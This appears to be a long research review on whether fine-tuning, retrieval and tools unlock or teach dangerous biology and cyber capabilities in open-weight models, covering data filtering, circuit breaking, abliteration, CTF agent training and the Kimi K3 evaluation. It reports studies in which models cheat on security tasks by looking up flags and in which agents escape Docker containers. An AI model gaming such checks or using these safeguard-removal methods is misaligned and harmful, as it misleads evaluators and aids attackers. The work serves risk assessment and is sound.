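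The second case is a model that knows all the relevant facts but never combines them. For example, it might recite the timetable of every railway line but never work out a journey with a change of trains. Donoway and colleagues call it elicitation when a model makes better use of components it already knows. If repeated sampling never produced such a journey, Li and Liu would probably place it behind a barrier, and so closer to creation.

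It seems more useful here to ask how little help the model needs. If it plans journeys correctly once someone tells it to work step by step, it already had the ability. If it needs training on hundreds of worked journeys, the training has taught it a method of planning, even though it supplied no timetables. If the prompt has to name the station where the passenger changes trains, the prompt supplies the hard part of the answer, as the dictionary did in the translation example.

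In the third case, somebody fine-tunes a model on harmless material and it gets better at something harmful. One explanation is that the training damaged a safeguard, which Jain and colleagues warn can happen even when the new task seems unrelated. If so, the model already had the harmful skill, and this counts as elicitation even though it was unintended.

The harmless material may instead have taught the model something that carries over. Ordinary laboratory methods are also useful for dangerous work, and a model that learns them for the first time has gained a capability, whatever the trainer intended. A researcher can test which happened by giving the same training to a model that never learned the hazardous subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. If that model also improves, it is learning from the material.

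The line between unlocking and teaching is blurred because every definition depends on a limit that someone has to choose, such as which prompts are reasonable or how many attempts are realistic. This is usually not a serious problem for judging threats, which depends on how many examples and how much expertise and effort it takes to get useful help out of a released model, all of which vary by degree. A skill that takes five examples to bring out and one that takes fifty are about equally available to an attacker who has fifty, whether researchers call the training unlocking or teaching.

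The distinction is most useful for predicting who else could make the same modification. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, while teaching a missing one takes more information. Others can probably repeat a group's work if it unlocked a skill with a handful of ordinary examples. If the group had to teach the skill from a large specialist collection, others would need that collection or a similar one, at least until someone publishes the trained model.

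## Training in knowledge the model lacks

To find out how hard it is to teach a model a dangerous subject, researchers need a model that has never learned it. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built are much better for this than ordinary released models, because outsiders seldom know what text those were trained on. The team chose all the training text and also trained a matching model without the filter, so they knew roughly what the filtered models had missed and how well they would have done without the filter.

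### How the team kept the knowledge out

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the final phase of 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material. The stricter filter removed documents containing two or more terms from a list of biological keywords. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the final phase and restored those it classed as harmless, which reduced the share removed in that phase from about 9 per cent to 5. The team replaced the removed documents with other or repeated text, so every model still trained on the same number of tokens.

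The team measured what the models knew using WMDP-Bio, a public proxy benchmark with questions on subjects such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing should get 25 per cent right. But always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent, so a model can do fairly well without knowing any biology.

The team therefore made two cleaner versions. For the first, they showed three other language models the answers without the questions, discarded the questions those models still got right, and kept 868. For the second, which has 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the tested model assigned to each answer separately, so it could not choose by comparing the four answers. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on this second version.

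### What fine-tuning brought back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific documents. They went through the documents twice, for a total of about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. (In each step, the training algorithm processes a batch of text and adjusts the model's weights.) None of the earlier studies they compared had fine-tuned for as many steps.

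The team reports that the filtered models learned slowly, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best safeguards added after pretraining. It is less clear how much of the missing knowledge had returned by the end. O'Brien and colleagues describe "substantial resistance" over the whole run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, say the same experiment showed that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps. Both descriptions could be right if the filtered models came close to the unfiltered one only near the end.

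The filter forces an attacker to find suitable text and train the model on it, but this takes little training by a developer's standards. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06 per cent of the number used to pretrain the models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for one such run would cost less than $100, provided that the attacker already had suitable text and knew how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands.

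### Missing and suppressed knowledge

The same experiments included models that were trained on the biology texts and then put through circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes harmful material. Before any fine-tuning, these models scored about as low as the filtered ones, slightly lower on the cleaned multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on the version that hid the other answers. A tester with only those scores could not have told which models had never learned the subject.

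Fine-tuning on biology text quickly restored the circuit-broken models' knowledge, and the earlier comparison showed that even unrelated text was enough. The filtered models had to learn the facts from the new text, and they did so slowly.

Other safeguards added after pretraining have a similar record. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) noted that a few steps of fine-tuning could undo both refusals and "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget a subject. They presented a method that they said could survive hundreds of steps. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison, partly because two later studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. They wrote that attackers could still undo existing methods within several hundred steps, and often sooner.

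Knowledge left out of training is sometimes only somewhat harder to train in than knowledge suppressed by unlearning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They compared two kinds of filtering with unlearning by measuring how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much text as a model after unlearning. A model trained with individual medical words and phrases removed instead needed 13 times as much as the unlearning model.

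The likely reason is that filtering whole documents leaves a good deal of medical content in the training data, in passing remarks and in articles about other things. Rathi and Radford estimate that their largest document-filtered model was as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. The model trained with individual words filtered out matched an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtered models therefore differ in how much they know, and an attacker has to teach more to those that know less.

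After chat training, Rathi and Radford's filtered models would answer ordinary health questions, but they lacked the relevant knowledge and often produced nonsense. One described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Some other answers were fluent but completely false.

Filtering looked less robust in a study of smaller models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medical documents from the training text, then fine-tuned the models on medical research papers. A filtered model with about a billion weights needed only around 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. This probably overstates how much medicine it had learned, because the measure counts every word of a paper, and a model can improve on it by picking up the style and vocabulary of medical research.

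Glarou and Jaggi then tried to make the subject harder to learn. During pretraining, they regularly added a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning to learn the subject as a model whose training data had only been filtered. Applying unlearning to a filtered model after pretraining increased the fine-tuning needed by only about half.

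These results make it harder to judge whether a model lacks knowledge by how fast it learns, as O'Brien and colleagues' experiments seem to allow. A model may learn slowly because it lacks the knowledge or because its developer trained it in a way that makes the subject hard to learn. Fast learning is also ambiguous, since the model may be recovering suppressed knowledge or only learning what the test rewards. Comparing it with a model whose training data was deliberately filtered helps to avoid both mistakes, especially if the test measures factual knowledge.

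### How far the Deep Ignorance result carries

The unfiltered model in O'Brien and colleagues' study did not know much biology. The team stopped training once it scored 50 per cent on the original version of WMDP-Bio, only four points more than always choosing the longest answer would score, so the filter had a modest amount of knowledge to keep out. The team did not test larger models. A much larger model trained on far more text might piece together more from material the filter missed, or learn faster from the same documents.

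Even the cleaned questions may not measure knowledge alone. In a side experiment, the team added documents containing false biology to the last phase of training. They expected this to make the models harder to teach, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. False statements can't have taught the models the right answers, so the team suspects that the documents made them familiar enough with the subject to use remaining clues in the questions. Some of the improvement after fine-tuning on real biology could have the same cause, in which case the models learned even less than their scores suggest.

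O'Brien and colleagues point out that another way of fine-tuning might work better than theirs, so their result is only a lower limit on what an attacker could recover. They studied one field, and their questions test recall of facts, whereas laboratory work also takes practical skill and judgement. Their open-book test also showed that filtering does not stop a model from using facts that somebody puts in its prompt.

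### Why halving the data changed little

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to suggest the opposite. The company filtered out hazardous text and also cut several collections of biological pretraining data by about half. Wallace and colleagues checked the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general science and mathematics tests. OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biological data in the same way. The team gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss so refusals would not distort the comparison.

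Wallace and colleagues conclude that cutting the data from gpt-oss's training had no substantial effect. If it had, the model should have done worse at biology than expected from its general scores, but it did about as well as o4-mini.

Both findings can be true, because halving the text on a subject is very different from removing all of it. If a developer deletes each document with a probability of one half, a fact that appears in only one document has a 50 per cent chance of disappearing, but a fact in ten documents has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Most established biology appears in far more than ten documents, so it would still appear many times in the remaining half. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on their subject, which takes out common facts as well as rare ones.

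The models and tests also differed. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI tested has well over ten times as many weights as the Deep Ignorance models, and OpenAI had trained it extensively to reason. In several of OpenAI's biology tests, a model has to find what went wrong in an experiment or protocol. A strong model may be able to work out some of those answers from general science, but it can't work out an obscure fact about a virus that way.

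OpenAI's comparison is also the weaker experiment, because the company did not train a second gpt-oss on the full biological data. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which may differ in many other ways, so the comparison could easily miss a small loss of capability from removing some of that data.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that the result may also be mildly reassuring. If gpt-oss performs as expected with half the data, an attacker may not gain much by training it on more text of the same kind. That seems reasonable for ordinary biology, where the model has probably already learned most of what the extra text contains. The argument is weaker for specialised material that OpenAI filtered out entirely or that was never in the training data, because an attacker could still supply something new.

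### Models of DNA and proteins

Biological sequence models, which train on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have no refusals to remove. Biologists use them to predict, for instance, whether a mutation will stop a protein from working. These models do not hold conversations, so developers worried about misuse can't train them to refuse requests and may instead leave out some training data. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. If a modified Evo 2 becomes better at predicting these viruses, the improvement can't have come from removing refusals.

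Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could supply what Evo 2 had missed. When they trained it on some species of virus, it quickly learned to predict the sequences of a closely related species that they had held back. It improved much less on more distant relatives. In one family of viruses, a measure of the model's uncertainty fell by about 20 per cent, and in another it hardly changed. The gains depended heavily on what the new data contained, as one would expect if the fine-tuning was teaching the model something new.

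The results for mutations are harder to interpret because Evo 2 may already have had much of the ability before fine-tuning, even though its developers had left the relevant genomes out of its training data. Wei and colleagues compared the model's predictions with laboratory measurements, using a score on which 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement in ranking. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an older protein model whose developers had not left out these viruses. But the team got 0.159 on a similar set of mutations without fine-tuning, by fitting a simple formula to Evo 2's internal activations.

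A good part of Evo 2's apparent latent ability probably came from the laboratory measurements that Wei and colleagues used to fit the formula. They applied the same procedure to Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model that had not trained on genomes. Evo 2's score was 53 per cent higher, which puts Llama's at about 0.10.

Models that got better at predicting sequences did not always get better at predicting what a virus does. Fine-tuning on influenza made Evo 2 much better at predicting influenza sequences, but improved its estimates of how harmful a strain would be by only about 5 per cent. Wei and colleagues call the mutation scores modest and say the model's abilities are not easy to exploit for harm.

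Nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with these results. In another 2025 study, Black and colleagues improved some of the model's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that this study lacked the same comparison. Maiwald's group made the comparison for proteins by training their own models, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, both with and without viral proteins. Leaving those proteins out made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and barely affected their predictions for other sequences. The largest model's average score on viral mutations fell by 0.124.

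Models that had seen the viral proteins did better than those that had not, so the filter had left real gaps. An attacker with the missing proteins could fill these gaps by fine-tuning on them, which restored average performance at every model size and cost less than $80 in computing in the most expensive case. Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of finding suitable data. They consider this omission reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. They trained only one model of each kind, and they measured skill at prediction rather than the ability to cause harm.

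Maiwald and colleagues, who gave models of every size the same amount of pretraining text, found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training to recover the missing knowledge. The larger models learned faster from each step but had more to recover. Rathi and Radford, who gave larger models more text, found that the share fell as their language models grew. Neither team trained a model nearly as large as gpt-oss, so it is hard to predict from their results how well filtering would protect a leading open-weight release.

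Training on harmless data can restore some of the capability lost to filtering. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its average score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63 per cent of the original gap to the unfiltered model, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. In chemistry, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues trained language models already free of refusals on harmless chemistry, which closed about 40 per cent of the gap to a stronger model on hazardous tasks (*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, 2026). Refusal removal can't explain either improvement, though each may have come partly from the models making better use of what they already knew.

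## Training in cyber skills

An attack on a practice computer system either works or fails, and software can check which. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a program compares the text a model submits with the hidden flag. The program can mark thousands of attempts without an expert, and a trainer can use the successful ones as examples. By contrast, someone who trains a model in biology needs text or measurements that experts have produced, and may have to run an experiment to check an answer.

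The model usually does these exercises as an agent. A surrounding program, or scaffold, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output and prompts it for the next step. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) that automatic checking makes such agents unusually easy to improve. They add that attackers can afford many attempts, since ransomware victims pay over a billion dollars a year.

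Automatic checking also makes rare successes useful, because the attacker knows immediately which of many attempts worked. This helps only if the attacker can start over each time. A copy of a program on the attacker's own computer allows any number of attempts, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker gets only one attempt at a target like the login page.

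### How often models refuse

Removing refusals can help only if the model refuses, and many models rarely refuse security exercises. When Wei and colleagues sorted an open-weight agent's failures into categories, refusal wasn't one of them. The agent typically ran out of steps, repeated the same command or submitted the wrong flag. Such exercises resemble ordinary security training, which may be why models rarely refuse them.

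Models are more likely to refuse when a request openly asks for something harmful. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder to rewrite safe programs to contain a well-known security flaw. The largest, with 14 billion weights, refused every time. The 7-billion-weight model refused 73 per cent of requests based on one collection of programs but 5 per cent of those based on another. The 3-billion-weight model almost never refused.

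The team then abliterated all three models, which almost eliminated refusals. The largest model inserted the flaw in 88 to 97 per cent of cases and the middle one in 89 to 90 per cent, but the smallest did so in only 25 to 48 per cent. Refusals had masked the largest model's skill, while the smallest was limited mostly by its ability. These rates could be somewhat low, because the team counted a program as safe if none of three automatic detectors flagged it. Adding a known flaw to a program is also much easier than breaking into a computer, so even the largest model's score is little evidence of its ability to carry out an attack.

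### What an attacker can gain for $36

Wei and colleagues measured how far an attacker could improve an agent with a little computing and no outside help. Their hypothetical attacker has an open-weight model and an automatic check, but no stronger model to copy and no expert data. They excluded outside help because it would have obscured whether the resulting danger came from the model or the help. The budget was 8 hours on an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, at a cost of under $36.

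They compared five kinds of modification. The attacker could let the agent attempt a task repeatedly, or allow it more rounds of commands in each attempt. The model could also read its own failed attempt and add advice to its instructions, or redesign the workflow in its scaffold. Finally, the attacker could fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts, which the team calls self-training. Only self-training changes the model's weights.

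The best result was a relative improvement of more than 40 per cent. The team used InterCode CTF, a benchmark drawn from a competition for high-school students, and kept 36 of its tasks for testing. Their agent, built on the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, initially solved 58 per cent of these in a single attempt. Raising that by 40 per cent gives about 81 per cent, a gain of 23 percentage points.

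The paper's analysis of failures shows roughly what each modification contributed. The starting figures differ slightly because the team estimated them in different ways.

| Modification | Changes the weights? | Unsolved test tasks out of 36, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts instead of one | No | 15.1 → 7.0 |
| Ten attempts, with new advice after each failure | No | 16.2 → 6.7 |
| 30 rounds per attempt instead of 20 | No | 16.2 → 15.1 |
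| Redesigned workflow | No | 16.2 → 13.2 |
| Self-training | Yes | 16.2 → 16.6 or 16.8, depending on the length of training |

Most of the gain came from repeating the task. After ten attempts, the agent that also revised its instructions did only slightly better than the one that just repeated the task. Wei and colleagues still found that the revising agent searched more efficiently, and they rated it the greater risk.

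The evidence for self-training is inconsistent. Wei and colleagues report that the model trained for the shorter time consistently beat the original on the test tasks, yet in their failure analysis it left slightly more of them unsolved. Any benefit was probably small, because the model had only 33 successful attempts to learn from and the process took 7.1 of the 8 hours available, leaving time for very few further attempts. Longer training made the agent's behavior less varied, and the average number of tasks on which it got stuck repeating itself rose from 0.9 to 1.8.

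The 40 per cent figure therefore mainly reflects elicitation. The agent could already solve many of these tasks some of the time, and the extra attempts made it more likely that one would succeed. An attacker with only one attempt at a target would gain less. The agent also had little existing skill to draw out on harder tasks. In a typical attempt at Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional competitions, it solved only two or three, and allowing 30 rounds instead of 10 made almost no difference.

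### Training on security exercises

Studies have found larger gains from training models on successful attempts by stronger models. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two larger open-weight models attempt 658 capture-the-flag exercises. They kept 486 attempts that ended with the correct flag and fine-tuned smaller models on them.

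In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 4 billion weights to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary user account. They first fine-tuned it on 2,000 successful attempts by a stronger open-weight model. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model practised on automatically generated systems and received a reward each time software confirmed that it had gained control.

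| Study | Model | Test | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | Average over three capture-the-flag benchmarks | 13.3% | 18.9% |
| | Qwen3, 14 billion | | 20.1% | 25.7% |
| | Qwen3, 32 billion | | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 12 Linux scenarios, 10 attempts at each | 40.8% | 79.2% after fine-tuning, 93.3% after reinforcement learning |

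Zhuo and colleagues' largest model improved on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Its score on Cybench rose from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent, or from two tasks to seven. After training, its overall average was slightly higher than those of the two models that had supplied its training examples, which scored 24.5 and 30.3 per cent. The training may also have passed on some human expertise, because the team sometimes gave those models published solutions as hints. The team deleted the hints from the training examples, but the hints had already improved the models' attempts.

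The largest model improved almost in proportion to the number of examples. This looks more like learning new skills than recovering hidden ones, which often took only one example in the password experiments. But some of the improvement could have come from using the tools more reliably.

Normann and colleagues' results are harder to classify. The original model succeeded in 49 of 120 attempts, so it already had some of the skill. Across the three prompts the team tried, its success rate ranged from about 22 to 42 per cent, while the fully trained model stayed near 90 per cent, so none of these prompts closed the gap. But the team measured success per attempt and did not report how often the original model would have succeeded at least once in many attempts. The training may therefore largely have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do.

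The team left Docker escapes out of the practice systems. A Docker container is a closed-off environment for running software, and the trained model escaped from one in only 2 of 10 attempts, although it succeeded in every attempt at the other 11 scenarios. Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion weights, escaped every time without any of this training. Normann and colleagues suspect that the small model had learned too little about Docker in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens skills a model already has.

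Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, as in the password experiments, so Normann and colleagues first gave the model examples from the stronger model. Reinforcement learning then raised its success rate by another 14 points, without an expert grading the attempts. The whole training run cost about $121 in computing.

Other teams have reported similar gains. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion weights that was trained for penetration testing, which means making authorised attacks to find weaknesses. After fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions, it completed 72.72 per cent of one benchmark, more than twice its original score. But OpenAI's own cyber fine-tuning of gpt-oss produced little improvement.

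### What automatic checking misses

An agent can submit a correct flag without breaking into anything. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that 21 of 22 models cheated on offensive security tasks under ordinary test conditions. For example, a model with internet access can look up published solutions. Its score then overstates how well it would do against a real target.

The same problem can affect training. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that the CTF-Dojo team accepted attempts as training examples because they ended in the correct flag, without checking how the agent had found it. A model trained on such examples could learn shortcuts that would be useless outside the exercises. Normann and colleagues generated a new random secret for each attempt, so a model could not look up the answer.

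They still found that a reward can encourage bad habits. When one version of the training gave the model a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, it often tried familiar attacks before looking for evidence that they would work. Its success rate on practice systems it had not seen in training peaked at 90 per cent, then fell to 75 per cent as training continued, while its success rate on the training systems stayed high.

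### Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They published preliminary results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), when Moonshot had released the model but not its weights. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

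One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The agencies estimate that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts, compared with six or seven in 10 for the best closed models in earlier tests.

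The other test, ExploitBench, contains 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that the Chrome browser uses to run JavaScript. The model must develop an exploit, a working method of attack, for each one. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading US models 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

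Refusals probably don't explain these gaps. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. The agencies had also switched off the system-level safeguards used in the public versions of the US models, to measure those models' maximum capability. Kimi K3 therefore attempted the work but was less able to complete it, and removing any remaining refusals would probably do little to raise its scores.

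The results do not show how capable Kimi K3 could become if modified. The agencies report no attempt to train it further, and the exercises above suggest that training can produce large gains on the kinds of task it covers. The agencies also ran only a selected set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

One success in 10 attempts could still matter to an attacker who can try many networks. But real networks would probably be harder. The simulated network was deliberately built with a route through it, and it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The agencies also gave the model its initial access.

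An attacker can also get a more capable model by switching to a newer release, without modifying anything. GLM-5.2, which the agencies describe as the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, reached step 11 on average on the same network, six steps behind Kimi K3. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes a separate UK AISI finding that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

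## Supplying knowledge through search and tools

If a model doesn't refuse but lacks a fact, its user can supply the fact through retrieval instead of further training. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) used a typical setup in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. A search program looked through about 20 million Wikipedia paragraphs for the five that best matched each question, then added them to the model's input.

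Fine-tuning stores information in the weights, where it can affect every later answer and is included in every copy of the model. Retrieval adds passages to the model's input without changing the weights, so the model no longer has the information once the passages are removed. Retrieval is also much quicker than fine-tuning, since one paragraph may be enough to answer a question. But it works only if someone has written the fact down and the search program finds it.

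Retrieval doesn't remove refusals either. A model that refuses a question may go on refusing it with the answer in its prompt.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use biology they had never learned. The team took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a multiple-choice question about each. Experts were meant to be able to answer the questions from memory, while other people would find them hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test "closed-book", with only the questions, and "open-book", with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

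The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when given the abstract. Filtering had kept the facts out of the models, but they could still use facts in the text they were given. Models treated with circuit breaking failed to answer correctly even when that text contained the answer, so the two safeguards complement each other.

Anyone who downloads the weights can both fine-tune the model and give it the abstract, and no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who did both. This is probably because fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, as it had in the team's other experiments, while the abstract supplied the facts.

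The team deliberately made the test easy by putting a single abstract containing the answer in each prompt, so the models did not have to search for anything or combine sources. Good scores therefore show that filtered models can use a text about the subject when they are given one, but not that they can research the subject themselves.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that this ability could be useful in a closed model. A provider could leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights and connect the model to a database of it only for trusted users. The developer of an open-weight model can't control access this way, because users can attach any documents they have.

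### Finding the right page

The models in the open-book test had not been trained to refuse. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open-weight chat models that had been. The test used 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia articles, and varied the documents supplied with each question. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

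| Model | No documents | A document with the answer | Documents on the topic, without the answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Every model did far better when the documents it was given contained the answer. Documents that lacked the answer often lowered the scores, partly because the models responded only that the information was missing. An evaluator who connects a model to a poor collection of documents could therefore underestimate how much it can answer on its own.

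Refusals still appear to limit some models even when they have the right document. With that document, Phi-4 correctly answered 41.0 per cent of the harmful questions, compared with 91.9 per cent of a separate set of harmless ones. The two sets differ in other ways, but refusals probably explain much of the gap, so removing them would let a user get more from the same documents. Ministral did slightly better on the harmful questions than on the harmless ones, so removing its refusals would add little.

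Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave the models the right page, which a real system would have to find. When An and colleagues had a program search Wikipedia for answers to 5,592 harmful questions from existing safety tests, only 5.3 per cent of the sets of paragraphs it returned contained a harmful answer. Wikipedia probably doesn't answer many of those questions. A better search program would not help with the unanswered ones, though a different collection of documents might.

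### Whether retrieval weakens refusals

Retrieval can unintentionally make a model refuse less. An and colleagues tested 11 models, all released by 2024, and retrieval markedly changed the behaviour of eight, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3 per cent of the questions without documents and 9.2 per cent with them. For about four-fifths of the unsafe answers with documents, the model had received only passages that the team's automatic judges considered safe.

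Some of these answers put harmless information to harmful use. For example, one model used a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases the models added information from their training, although the prompt told them to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources. Retrieval made little difference to Zephyr, a model whose safety training had already been removed.

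Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, compared retrieval with abliteration. They let small open-weight models search Wikipedia or the web, and also tested abliterated copies without search. Qwen2.5-3B refused 96 per cent of one set of harmful requests on its own, 55 per cent with one of the web-search agents, and 6 per cent after abliteration. The figures for Gemma3-4B were 98, 78 and 75 per cent.

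The abliterated copies refused least on both of the team's tests of harmful requests, but some of the search agents refused less than those copies on questions about social bias. Search can thus weaken refusals considerably, but editing the weights is more dependable for someone who wants help with a harmful task.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Yu and colleagues concluded that the effect was largely independent of what the model retrieved. But Indira Saravanan and Fraser found the fewest harmful answers when the documents were unrelated to the question, and documents on the topic clearly raised the rate in only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. That model refused one question about a chemical weapon, but when given related pages, it said they did not contain the answer and then gave its own. The findings may differ partly because Yu's agents chose their own searches.

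Retrieved text can also make a model refuse more often. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found that harmful passages among the retrieved documents could make a model refuse a harmless question, depending on how its developer had trained it.

### A searching model and a searching person

O'Brien and colleagues raise an objection to their own open-book result. If a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. This is narrower than the general objection that the information is online anyway. It is a strong objection to their test, because the questions were supposed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. It is weaker when the person doesn't know what to search for, can't follow what they find, or gets stuck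 using it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, some for as long as 13 hours. The models included Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. After statistical adjustment, access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The 4.16-fold improvement reported in the paper is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy rates.

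Models failed to help on only one of the eight sets, a virology design task for which the team gave participants the key scientific paper. People without models scored 0.582 and people with them scored 0.534, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper meant participants had to interpret the literature rather than search for it. If so, much of the benefit of using a model comes from finding the right source. But this evidence is weak, because the team accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and the models sometimes refused.

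The team also had language models analyse participants' written answers. Major error correction was 37 percentage points more common among people with models, though the true difference could plausibly be from 6 to 67 points. Lists of sources were 16 points more common. Only 12 per cent of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help, while 35 per cent named explanations of concepts and 25 per cent finding information. A search engine can find a document, but it doesn't usually explain the document or detect a reader's misunderstanding.

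These models had already learned a good deal of biology, so the study can't separate that knowledge from what they retrieved. Testing O'Brien's objection would require comparing people who have a search engine with people who have both a search engine and a model that lacks the knowledge, which neither team did.

The advantage was much smaller in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate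 steps tracked.

The models helped more with some tasks than with others. People with models first requested materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong and novices could not easily spot the mistakes. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded at that task, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without.

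Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues think that demonstration may teach some laboratory skills better than text, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A model can't retrieve a skill that nobody has written down, and even a good written description may not teach it. But this is less of a barrier for some tasks than experts assume. The team had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it.

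### Scientific tools

Some tools produce information that is not in any document. A protein-design program, for instance, can propose a molecule that nobody has described before, although its output is only a prediction until someone tests it.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. These tools can be hard for a novice to use, so a language model that can run them may add more capability than one that only fetches documents. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, notes that even general-purpose models do well on biology research when they have suitable tools. In Zhang's study, people with models averaged 0.778 on one programming task from this benchmark, compared with 0.167 for people without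 them.

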